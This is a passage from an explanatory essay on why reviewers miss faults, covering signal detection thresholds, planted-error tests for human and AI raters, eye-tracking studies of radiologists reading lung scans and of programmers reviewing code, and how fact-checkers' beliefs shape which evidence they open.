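Forcing all radiologists to use one threshold could therefore harm patients. In the researchers' simulations, even the best single threshold left patients slightly worse off than letting radiologists choose their own, while raising the skill of the weakest quarter of radiologists helped considerably. A radiologist who misjudges her own skill will also set a threshold that looks like an unusual preference.

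Expectations matter too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for people who check AI-assisted work. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the rater should report an item when the evidence favors a fault by at least

(sound items / faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Ben reports an item when his impression is about 7.4 times as likely to come from a faulty answer as from a sound one. If he knows that half the answers are faulty, he is acting as if a false alarm were 7.4 times as bad as a miss. But his labels would be the same if he thought only 12% were faulty and weighed the two mistakes equally.

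People's judgments depend partly on how common they think faults are. In search experiments, making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications, describes shifts in threshold as the main cause. Searchers may also give up sooner, so some of the extra misses may be targets they never looked at.

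Even the way work is presented can move a threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the recommending assistant's account of how carefully it had worked. Without an account, the models rejected 99% of the faulty recommendations and 39% of the sound ones. With a detailed account, they rejected all of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. Estimated sensitivity hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The researchers calculated that the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a miss were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

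Three of the five models produced most of the shift. When the reviews were shown without restaurant names, about 60% of the false alarms included an objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that objection and cut false alarms sharply, so much of the apparent strictness came from leaving the names out of the display.

### How many items, and which ones

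Two raters can disagree because one flags more items than the other, or because they flag different items. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, separates the two with an identity that holds for any pair of yes-or-no raters:

total disagreement = difference in flagging rates + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement.

Suppose two raters review 100 interviews. The first flags 70 people as possibly depressed, the second flags 32, and 31 people are on both lists. The first rater flags 39 people whom the second does not, and the second flags one whom the first does not, so they disagree about 40 people. The difference in their flagging rates accounts for 38 of these disagreements, and the other two come from choosing different people. If both raters had flagged 50 people, with 30 in common, they would also disagree about 40, but all 40 disagreements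 would come from choosing different people.

Lin made 880 raters by combining 11 open language models with various instructions, answer formats and scoring rules, then had them score 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. The reference was the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire, which screens for depression but does not diagnose it. Lin selected the 540 raters that had at least a 70% chance of scoring a random participant who screened positive above a random one who did not. On average, two of these raters disagreed on 40% of participants. Differences in how often the raters flagged participants accounted for 38 percentage points of this disagreement, and other differences accounted for 2.3.

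Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, closely resemble Anna and Ben. They ranked participants almost equally well, and d′ works out to about 1.3 for Qwen and 1.2 for Mistral. But per 100 people, of whom 30 screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. This gap in thresholds is hard to attribute to a difference in values, since reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically moved the share of people flagged by 21 points.

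Since most of the disagreement came from differences in flagging rates, Lin adjusted each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of 40 participants with known questionnaire results. On the remaining participants, disagreement fell from 40% to 20% and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%.

The remaining 20% is much more than the 2.3 points the identity had attributed to flagging different people. When one rater flags nearly everybody, its list includes almost all of a stricter rater's picks, even if the two rank people quite differently. Those differences show up only when the lists are of similar length. When Lin had each rater flag the same number of people, pairs still disagreed about 18%. A small second term is therefore weak evidence that two raters perceive the same things, at least when their flagging rates are far apart.

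Less disagreement isn't always an improvement, either. Another way of recalibrating the scores cut disagreement to 16%, but the typical rater then caught only 42% of the participants who screened positive.

### Where known answers come from

An oversight team can create known answers by inserting errors into sound items and mixing the altered items into the normal workload. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how one journal invited 607 reviewers to assess three published trial reports into which it had inserted nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average.

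Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. He did not measure false positives, so we can't tell whether the best system was more sensitive or just flagged more.

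Measuring the false-alarm rate requires items without planted faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran its systems on clean copies of papers and had a panel judge whether each flag was clearly false. Among the leading systems, the panel rejected 67% of the flags about mathematics in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Because these percentages are shares of flags, a developer would also need to know how many sound passages the systems could have flagged to calculate d′.

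You can't learn much about one rater from a handful of planted faults. A rater who catches half of all faults in the long run will usually catch between 6 and 14 on a test with 20. If a rater catches all five faults on a short test, the formula for d′ gives infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

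Many airports have long tested screening officers on the job with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the officer afterwards whether she caught them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some of these images look unrealistic. If an officer learns to recognize the fakes, her score will overstate how well she detects real weapons.

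Planted faults can also change the behavior they are used to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials that always contained a T, with feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the regular trials. In a version with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the matching target. If a team plants only unsafe doses, its raters may get better at finding unsafe doses but not other faults.

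Later outcomes avoid these problems. A bug that surfaces after release shows that the reviewer who approved the code missed something. But outcomes arrive late, and often for only one of the two decisions. If a reviewer rejects the code, nobody learns whether it would have failed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that, in its model, no test can identify the better-informed of two decision makers when decisions come one after another and the observer never sees what the other choice would have led to. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem because untreated pneumonia becomes apparent later and because chance gave each radiologist a similar mix of patients. If a team sends its hardest items to its best reviewers, those reviewers may miss more faults than their colleagues simply because they see more. To compare reviewers fairly, the team would have to assign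 at least some items at random or give everyone the same planted ones.

### When there is no right answer

All of these measurements compare a rater's answers with an answer key. If the key contains a value judgment, a rater who disagrees with that judgment will look as if she missed evidence.

Suppose a developer marks 100 answers as faulty, and 40 of them are frank medical answers that Ruth doesn't report because she considers their risks acceptable. She is as perceptive as Anna and reports 84% of the other 60, or about 50, and 16% of the sound answers. Her hit rate is then 50% and her false-alarm rate 16%, the same as Carla's. Training Ruth to read more carefully would not lead her to report the 40 medical answers, because she has already noticed their risks.

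Lin's identity still works without an answer key, because it uses only the two raters' labels. It can show that Ruth flags fewer answers than Paul, but not which of them should change. To reset their thresholds, someone would have to decide what share of answers should be flagged.

A developer can often find a narrower question that has a right answer. For example, whether a reply recommends more than the maximum safe dose is a matter of fact, and Paul and Ruth would both get it right. But there is no such answer to whether the reply is still the better one for an adult in severe pain, so a d′ for that question would measure only how closely a rater agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

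## How radiologists miss what is in front of them

Checking a rater's work against known answers can show how often she misses faults, but not whether she looked at them. Eye tracking can often show that. Radiology researchers have used it since the 1970s, mainly to find out why experts overlook lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer.

### What an eye tracker records

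A typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films the reflection from its surface. When the eye turns, the reflection moves relative to the center of the pupil, and software converts that shift into a point on the screen. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes fixations, in which the eye pauses on one spot for about a tenth of a second or longer, from saccades, the quick jumps between them. Dwell time is the total time the eye spends on a region.

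*Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) puts the error in the recorded gaze point at about one degree, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A fixation also doesn't show what the person noticed. She may look straight at something and fail to register it, and she can pay attention to things to the side of where she is looking.

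Still, the record is much better than her memory. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations, and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. So a rater who insists that she checked everything may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

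### Three ways to miss a nodule

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used gaze records to sort radiologists' misses into three kinds. They used chest X-rays on which they already knew where each nodule was. They counted a radiologist as looking at a nodule if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, about three centimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. For every nodule a radiologist failed to report, they checked whether the gaze had come that close and how long it had stayed there.

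| Where the eye went | Type of error | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never within 2.8 degrees | Search | about 30% |
| Within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 milliseconds | Recognition | about 25% |
| Within 2.8 degrees for longer | Decision | about 45% |

In a search error, the radiologist never looked directly at the nodule. In a recognition error, she looked at it too briefly to pick it out from the background. In a decision error, she looked long enough to see that something was there but dismissed it. About 70% of the misses were recognition or decision errors, in which the radiologist had looked at the nodule.

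The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study had only two readers, according to Van De Luecht and Reed's (2021) review of 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*. But Wu and Wolfe report similar proportions in a variety of later studies, and Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, says the three errors have traditionally been thought to be about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

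A larger experiment found even fewer search errors. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, asked seven experienced radiologists to find 81 nodules in 120 chest images. The radiologists missed 27% of the nodules. Four of the seven gave extra time for eye tracking on 45 of the images, which contained 33 of the nodules.

These four radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. That was half the average for the nodules they reported, but far more than the 0.9 seconds the researchers treated as the minimum for detection. In 65% of misses, they looked for over a second. When they correctly passed over a clear area, they moved on within a second 80% of the time.

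Manning and colleagues also calculated how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, contrast, edges and surroundings. The missed nodules were no less conspicuous than the others, though the range of sizes and contrasts was limited. The researchers suggest that a radiologist can see a nodule clearly and still take it for something harmless because it looks so much like normal anatomy.

### Scrolling through a scan

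A computed tomography (CT) scan shows the chest as a stack of slices, which the radiologist scrolls through. It contains far more to look at than an X-ray, and search errors seem to be more common. *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin and colleagues, 2015) tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists as they read 40 scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each five millimeters wide. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue on average, and their gaze took in between 86 and 143 of the nodules.

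The least successful radiologist reported 47 of the 100 nodules her gaze reached, missing 53, and the most successful reported 103 of 124, missing 21. They also missed 57 and 33 nodules, respectively, that their gaze never reached. These search errors made up more than half of each radiologist's misses, compared with 30% in the 1978 study.

In another experiment, Drew and colleagues tracked 24 radiologists as they read lung scans and found that they fell into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then did the same for another part. "Scanners" looked all over each slice and moved slowly to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed put search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review, reports that drillers made more recognition errors but had better results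 overall. Wu and Wolfe think there is too little data to recommend either method. Drillers also read about 45 chest scans a week, compared with 20 for scanners, so practice may explain some of their advantage.

### The gorilla in the lung

In the same experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe added a picture of a gorilla to the last of the five scans. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, reports that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

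The radiologists spent an average of nearly six seconds on the slices with the gorilla, but only about a third of a second looking at the gorilla. Wu and Wolfe therefore class most of these misses as recognition errors. The radiologists were searching for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was large, irregular and dark. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for this failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. Five in six of the radiologists missed the gorilla, so a majority vote among them would have missed it too.

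Several radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a doctor looking for pneumonia knows she might also find cancer. Wolfe's group responded by asking non-experts to look for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything from three broad categories, such as animals or hats. The participants found the specific pictures easily but missed over 30% of the category items, even though they knew these counted. Other researchers have hidden medically relevant surprises in scans, including a large breast mass. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found only five papers that specifically investigated the effect in radiology.

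### Misses after a first finding

Radiologists are also more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that such misses make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error. The older name, "satisfaction of search", comes from a 1960s theory that a radiologist who finds something feels satisfied and stops looking.

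Early stopping is at most part of the cause. In one early test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. In another, they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Laboratory searches for letters suggest that a first find uses up attention and memory. People are especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. However, people who searched for less time after their first find missed more.

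A first finding can also change how willing radiologists are to report a second. Berbaum and Krupinski's *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* describes an experiment that added nodules to chest images containing other abnormalities. The nodules did not affect how accurately radiologists detected the other abnormalities (p = 0.93) or how long they spent on the images (p = 0.58), but made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (p < 0.001). In signal detection terms, their threshold rose while their sensitivity stayed the same. This seems unlikely to be a change in values, since an extra nodule gives a radiologist no reason to care less about the patient's other problems.

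### Problems with the three categories

Recognition errors are separated from decision errors by a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for how long the radiologist looked at the abnormality. Kundel and colleagues set it at 600 milliseconds, while Manning and colleagues used a second. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and doesn't report it has made a decision error by the first standard and a recognition error by the second. Adamo and colleagues object to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others.

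Berbaum and colleagues tried an alternative, asking radiologists to describe their search aloud. More misses looked like failures of recognition, and fewer like conscious decisions, than the dwell times had suggested. But the radiologists missed fewer abnormalities while talking, so the method changed the behavior it was meant to measure.

DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* that radiologists can detect a nodule without becoming aware of it. They tracked the eyes of six radiologists reading 18 chest scans. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average, but their eyes stayed on the missed ones for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 at the same locations in normal scans. Their pupils were also larger, a sign of arousal. Six people without medical training showed no significant difference.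 The result is tentative because the study had so few participants. By the 600-millisecond standard, the average dwell time would make these misses recognition errors. They still count as missed evidence because the radiologists did not consciously take in the nodules.

Peripheral vision makes search errors harder to identify, because people can detect some abnormalities without looking directly at them. When Carmody and colleagues showed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, too briefly for people to look around the image, they still detected some nodules five degrees from where they were looking, though only about half as many. Radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' gaze covered about a quarter of the lung but roughly three quarters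 of the randomly placed nodules, so something in their peripheral vision had probably drawn their eyes towards the nodules.

However, radiologists very rarely reported a small nodule without looking near it. Of 992 correct detections in that experiment, 990 were within 50 pixels of the radiologist's gaze. A larger or more striking target would be easier to detect far from the point of gaze. In *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Rubin also describes a "remarkable variation" in how well radiologists detected nodules with their peripheral vision.

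Long dwell times are harder to interpret because they show that something held the radiologist's attention, but not what she concluded about it. In the experiment by Manning and colleagues, the longer radiologists looked at something they reported, the more confident they were. Van De Luecht and Reed note that people commonly assume the opposite, that longer looks mean less confidence. The radiologists also looked for a long time at harmless spots that they wrongly reported.

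### Showing readers where they looked

If radiologists often look at the nodules they miss, a computer could point them back to those places. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested this idea in 1990. After a first reading, they circled every spot where the reader's gaze had stayed for more than a second, and let the reader look again. Performance improved by 16%, while a second look without circles made no difference. The study had only three readers, according to Van De Luecht and Reed.

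Later results are mixed. Wu and Wolfe cite two 2017 experiments, by Drew and Williams and by Peltier and Becker, in which feedback about eye movements did not help people search. Circling the places where a radiologist looked for a long time also doesn't help with search errors, because the radiologist never looked at the abnormality. A computer could instead highlight the areas the radiologist never looked at, but experts skip many areas for good reason. Wu and Wolfe compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen without checking the floor.

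AI systems that mark suspicious areas influence more directly where radiologists look. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw a computer's marks while reading found abnormalities sooner and looked at them for longer, but took more time overall. The study contrasts this with work on mammograms by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI support also spent longer on abnormal areas and became more accurate, but looked at less of the breast. Looking at less of the image could be a problem when the AI misses something. If several radiologists see the same marks and neglect the same unmarked area, they will agree, and comparing their readings will not reveal the mistake.

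### What gaze can settle in a disagreement

Suppose one radiologist reports a small nodule on a CT scan and another does not. If the second radiologist's eyes never came near the nodule, she almost certainly didn't notice it and should look again. She might still not report it, since the radiologists in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues reported only about half to four fifths of the nodules their gaze reached. She would probably be more likely to report it if someone pointed it out than if she only glanced at it, but the gaze record alone can't show that she would change her mind.

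If a radiologist looks at a nodule for three seconds but doesn't report it, there are at least two possible explanations. She may have taken it for a blood vessel, in which case she misunderstood the evidence and a colleague could correct her. Or she may have thought there was a 10% chance it was a nodule and decided not to report anything below 20%, because follow-up scans cause worry and expose patients to radiation. That threshold might reflect her values, but it might also come from her instructions or from having just found something else. An eye tracker would record the same three seconds in every case, so someone would have to ask her what she thought the spot was, how likely she thought it was to be a nodule, and why she didn't report it.

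## What eye tracking shows about code reviewers

A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into the shared version. Davila and Nunes (2021) describe the usual steps in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*. The programmer submits the changed code with a short description. Each reviewer compares it with the old version, writes comments, and votes to accept it, reject it or send it back for more work. Like a radiologist, the reviewer looks for a small problem in material that is mostly fine. But a fault in code usually has no distinctive look, and the evidence for it may be in several places.

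Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a programmer writes the condition as `total > 50`. A customer whose order is exactly $50 still pays for shipping. Four people review the change. The first notices the fault and sends the change back. The second misses it and approves. The third notices it but approves anyway, because few orders come to exactly $50 and the shop needs the feature today. The fourth misses it but sends the change back because the variable names are confusing. The vote is two against two, and each side includes one person who saw the fault and one who didn't.

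Reviewers care about different things. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students what mattered most to them when reviewing code. About 45% of the answers were about whether the code worked, 26% about its readability and style, and 22% about how easy it was to understand. Untidy code can also take up reviewers' attention. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers reviewed a Java file containing deliberate errors of readability and organization, and they looked most at misused capital letters and declarations.

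### The first read-through

*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006) reports one of the earliest experiments on reviewers' gaze. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues gave five graduate students six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. The students knew what each program should do and that it contained exactly one logical fault, which they had five minutes to find. They usually read the whole program quickly from top to bottom before concentrating on particular parts, and looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time.

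The researchers measured how long each student took to read 80% of the lines for the first time. When this first scan took less than 0.8 times the average, students took up to 2.5 times as long as average to find the fault. After longer scans, they found it faster than average. Uwano and colleagues think a careful first scan helps a reviewer identify suspicious lines, while a hasty one leaves her stuck on irrelevant ones. But the study had only five students and 27 usable reviews, so one or two hasty students could have produced much of the pattern.

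In *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) repeated the experiment with novices and experts. The experts performed better and had shorter scan times, so a short scan can reflect skill as well as haste. Begel and Vrzakova later studied what kinds of code make a reviewer stop and check for a fault. They found recurring patterns of eye movement, which they linked to different reviewing strategies.

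Uwano and colleagues also asked the students what they had been thinking. Looking only at the code, the students gave general answers, such as that they had read the main function first. Their answers were much more specific when they watched a replay of their own eye movements. One said they had not checked a loop's condition, and another said they had assumed some input code was correct because it looked typical. Answers like these could help separate missed evidence from a deliberate decision, although people watching a replay may invent reasons they didn't have at the time.

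### Labels that redirect attention

What reviewers look at also depends on whether they think a person or a machine wrote the code. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to review six bug fixes for a Java charting program. They told each student that an automatic repair tool had written three of the fixes and a person the other three, regardless of who had written them. Students looked more at the code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. They also rated the supposedly human fixes as more readable and the supposedly automatic ones as better overall.

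The label made no significant difference to how long the students took, how often they accepted a fix or how accurately they judged it. But with only ten students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Yabesi and colleagues used the same charting program but varied the urgency of the fix and the seniority of its author. Students spent an average of 449 seconds on a fix labeled high priority and 406 seconds on one labeled low priority. They also looked more at the relevant tests for urgent fixes and rated those fixes higher in quality. Their accuracy was 70% for urgent fixes and 63% for the others, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.3). The author's seniority changed where the students looked but had no significant effect on time or accuracy.

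Two reviewers with the same values and skill could therefore read different parts of a change because they received different information about it.

### Human code with an AI label

The most detailed experiment on AI labels, reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations instead of students. They had seven years of experience on average. Each participant reviewed four pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a shared project. Each pull request was one Python file of about 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes to review it.

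People wrote all the code. The researchers took it from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, then inserted faults and untidy passages. They showed each passage to some participants with a label crediting it to CodeForgeAI, a made-up AI tool, and to others without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

Participants looked longer at the passages with the label, especially when the code was complex. On six lines with nested conditions, they spent about 5 seconds longer than the usual 15, an increase of a third. On a complex passage of 25 lines, they spent 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%. On short, simple passages, the label made hardly any difference.

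Participants' eye jumps stayed about the same length, roughly 85 to 110 pixels. Khojah and colleagues use this length to measure thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that these participants had only spent more time on it.

That conclusion relies heavily on one measure, the average length of a reviewer's eye jumps. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at her normal pace has checked it more thoroughly, but that average stays the same. Distrust of AI also may not fully explain the extra time, because the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as an explanation of its purpose.

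Twelve participants changed their criteria when they saw the label, and how they changed them depended on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those with less trust concentrated on the logic. One developer, who thought that AI mistakes could slip past automatic tests, spent about two minutes on a single labeled passage. The researchers learned about these changes from interviews and found no consistent gaze pattern that separated these 12 people from the 20 who kept their usual criteria.

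The experiment also doesn't show whether a reviewer who looks 60% longer catches more faults or just takes longer to reach the same verdict. Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether participants found the inserted faults, and told participants in advance that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

### One fault and three ways to miss it

Whether more looking helps depends on why reviewers miss faults. A reviewer who stops reading before the line with `total > 50` makes a search error. If her eyes pass over the line in a fifth of a second, she makes a recognition error. If she studies it for four seconds and approves the change, she makes a decision error under the radiologists' scheme. She may have misread the symbol, forgotten that the offer starts at exactly $50, or understood the fault and let it pass, like the third reviewer. Only the last of these is a difference in values, and as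 with the lung nodule, gaze alone can't identify it.

The radiologists' cut-offs also fit code badly. For a reviewer 70 centimeters from the screen, 2.8 degrees is about 3.4 centimeters, or about seven lines of small text. She could be reading several lines away from the shipping condition and still count as having looked at it. Even a typical tracking error of one degree covers two or three lines. Uwano and colleagues reduced this problem by using large type, which is practical for a 20-line program but less so for a real project.

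No study of ordinary code review seems to have sorted missed faults in this way. The closest evidence comes from programmers who already knew the code had a bug. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, asked 21 programmers to find up to eight real bugs in three large programs. The programmers read a report of each bug's symptoms and had up to 30 minutes to find the line responsible. They could ask a chatbot for help but could not run the code.

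Even the programmers who failed looked at the faulty line, but they didn't recognize the problem. Successful programmers spent longer on the line than they did, or came back to it. An earlier eye-tracking study of code review by Chandrika and colleagues also found that looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more faults.

A programmer who recognizes a bug will naturally go back to the line to make sure, so the longer look may be a result of finding the bug. It doesn't show that making reviewers look longer would fix the problem. The bug reports also helped the programmers reach the right area. Ordinary reviewers have no such reports, so they probably make more search errors than the participants did.

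### Which faults escape review

Project records can show what reviewers miss in practice, but not where they looked. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the system that runs Google's Chromebooks. The table gives some of the clearest contrasts.

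| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor synchronization of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

These numbers don't give the true miss rate for each type of defect, because the researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments and the missed ones by searching the project's bug tracker. If a reviewer overlooks a dangerous function that never causes trouble, the miss may not be recorded there. The contrast may therefore be exaggerated, but it fits the researchers' explanation that reviewers catch what they can recognize from a few lines.

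The C function `strcpy`, for example, copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available, and a reviewer who knows this can spot the risk from its name alone. To discover that a program uses memory after releasing it, she has to connect the release with a later use, which may be in another file. Davila and Nunes report that faults with such scattered evidence are hard to find, and that reviewers with better working memory tend to find more of them.

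Reviewers of Chromium OS were also less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more folders of code. The number of folders was the strongest predictor in the researchers' model. However, changes that touched more folders also tended to involve more files and lines, and the model doesn't separate these effects. The difficulty may therefore come from the amount of code as well as from the scattering of evidence.

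The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a defect was caught (p = 0.67). This could be because reviewers tend to overlook the same things, although riskier changes may also attract more reviewers. People who had often reviewed the same file were more likely to catch defects, while those with the most reviews overall were less likely to, perhaps because they were tired or rushed. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, possibly because reviewers are more careful with code that has already caused trouble.

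Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues (2022), in *Which bugs are missed in code reviews*, searched SmartSHARK, a dataset covering 77 open-source projects, and identified 187 bugs that came to light after reviewers had approved the code. Just over half were errors in what the program did, and 35 of these involved exception handling, the code that deals with unexpected events. Another eight were missing null checks, where the program doesn't allow for an absent value. Half of the bugs came from one project, Kafka, and the researchers didn't collect bugs that reviewers caught, so their figures don't show which kinds of bug reviewers are most likely to miss.

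### When the fault is a missing check

Suppose the shop adds a page that displays an invoice when a customer types in its number. The code never checks that the invoice belongs to that customer, so anyone can read anyone else's invoices. Every existing line does what its author intended, so a reviewer has no faulty line to look at, only a missing check to notice.

Paul and colleagues had the same difficulty when they traced missed defects back to the changes that introduced them. They normally started from the lines that a later fix had altered. But a security fix often just adds a check and alters no existing lines, so in those cases they used the lines immediately before and after the check.

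An eye-tracking researcher could similarly treat the line that fetches the invoice as the decisive passage, but almost every reviewer will look at that line, including those who never think about ownership. One reviewer might spend five seconds on it wondering whether the page is safe, while another might spend the same time working out a variable name. Judged by dwell time, both misses would count as decision errors, although the second reviewer never considered the problem. The 2006 experiment did include two omissions, a total with no starting value and a forgotten conversion between number types. The students found such faults under favorable conditions, since they had a complete specification and knew that something was wrong.

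A record of where reviewers looked can still show that they didn't check something. For example, another file might make the page safe by checking who owns the invoice before the new code runs. A reviewer who never opened that file didn't verify this during the review, whether she approved the page or objected to it. A log of opened files would also show this, without an eye tracker.

Fewer studies examine how reviewers move around large changes. According to *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), earlier studies mostly describe review as reading straight through the code and don't explain how reviewers approach large ones. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes a prototype by Cheng and colleagues that displays links between the code under review and related code elsewhere, and that made reviewers more efficient. Another prototype, iReview, predicts review quality from the reviewer's gaze and heartbeat.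 A low score could justify a second review, but the second reviewer would still have to think of the missing check.

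## Fact-checking, where beliefs steer what people look at

Fact-checkers often have to find the evidence themselves, whereas code reviewers can open the whole program. Suppose two raters, Dana and Leo, must label the claim "Burglary has risen since the mayor took office." Dana, who voted for the mayor, opens a household survey that found fewer burglaries. Leo, who voted against the mayor, opens police records that show more reports. Each reads one source carefully, and they give opposite labels. Each may have missed a source that would have changed their mind, and their politics may have influenced which one they opened.

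This makes it harder to tell missed evidence from a value difference in fact-checking than in the other two fields. Radiology researchers can mark a nodule on a scan and check whether the radiologist looked at it, but nobody can mark every page that a fact-checker might have opened. Fact-checkers are also more likely than radiologists to have an opinion about the answer before they start.

### Evidence outside the item

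Raters can agree well when they get the evidence along with the claim. For *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, two people independently judged whether cited documents supported 100 claims and reached a kappa of 0.80. Experts who verified claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, reached an alpha of only 0.39. The tests used different claims and coefficients, so supplying the evidence explains at most part of the gap.

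Some people don't think to look beyond the item they are judging. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Wineburg and McGrew in which journalists checked an article by searching for outside information about its content and author. College students and even history professors focused on the article itself and judged it less well. In another study, two 75-minute training sessions improved students' searches, which suggests that they had missed information earlier largely because they lacked skill.

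*How do professionals view the veracity of articles on Facebook*, a summary by the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes a study in which Šimko and colleagues withheld outside evidence from readers. They tracked the eyes of 44 high school students and seven journalists or fact-checkers on an imitation of Facebook. The site offered 50 articles on controversial subjects such as vaccination and migration, but hid the authors, publishers, likes and comments. Professionals judged 79% of the true articles correctly, compared with 58% for students, but their advantage was smaller on the false ones. The professionals said they missed being able to look up a publisher's reputation or verify figures online. Even if an eye tracker confirmed that a professional had read every word of an article, she would still lack the evidence she needed to judge it.

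Students who spent longer on the articles' content did better, and those who relied mainly on headlines and previews did worse. As with code review, this is only a correlation, and more capable students may simply read more.

### Where people look when they check a claim

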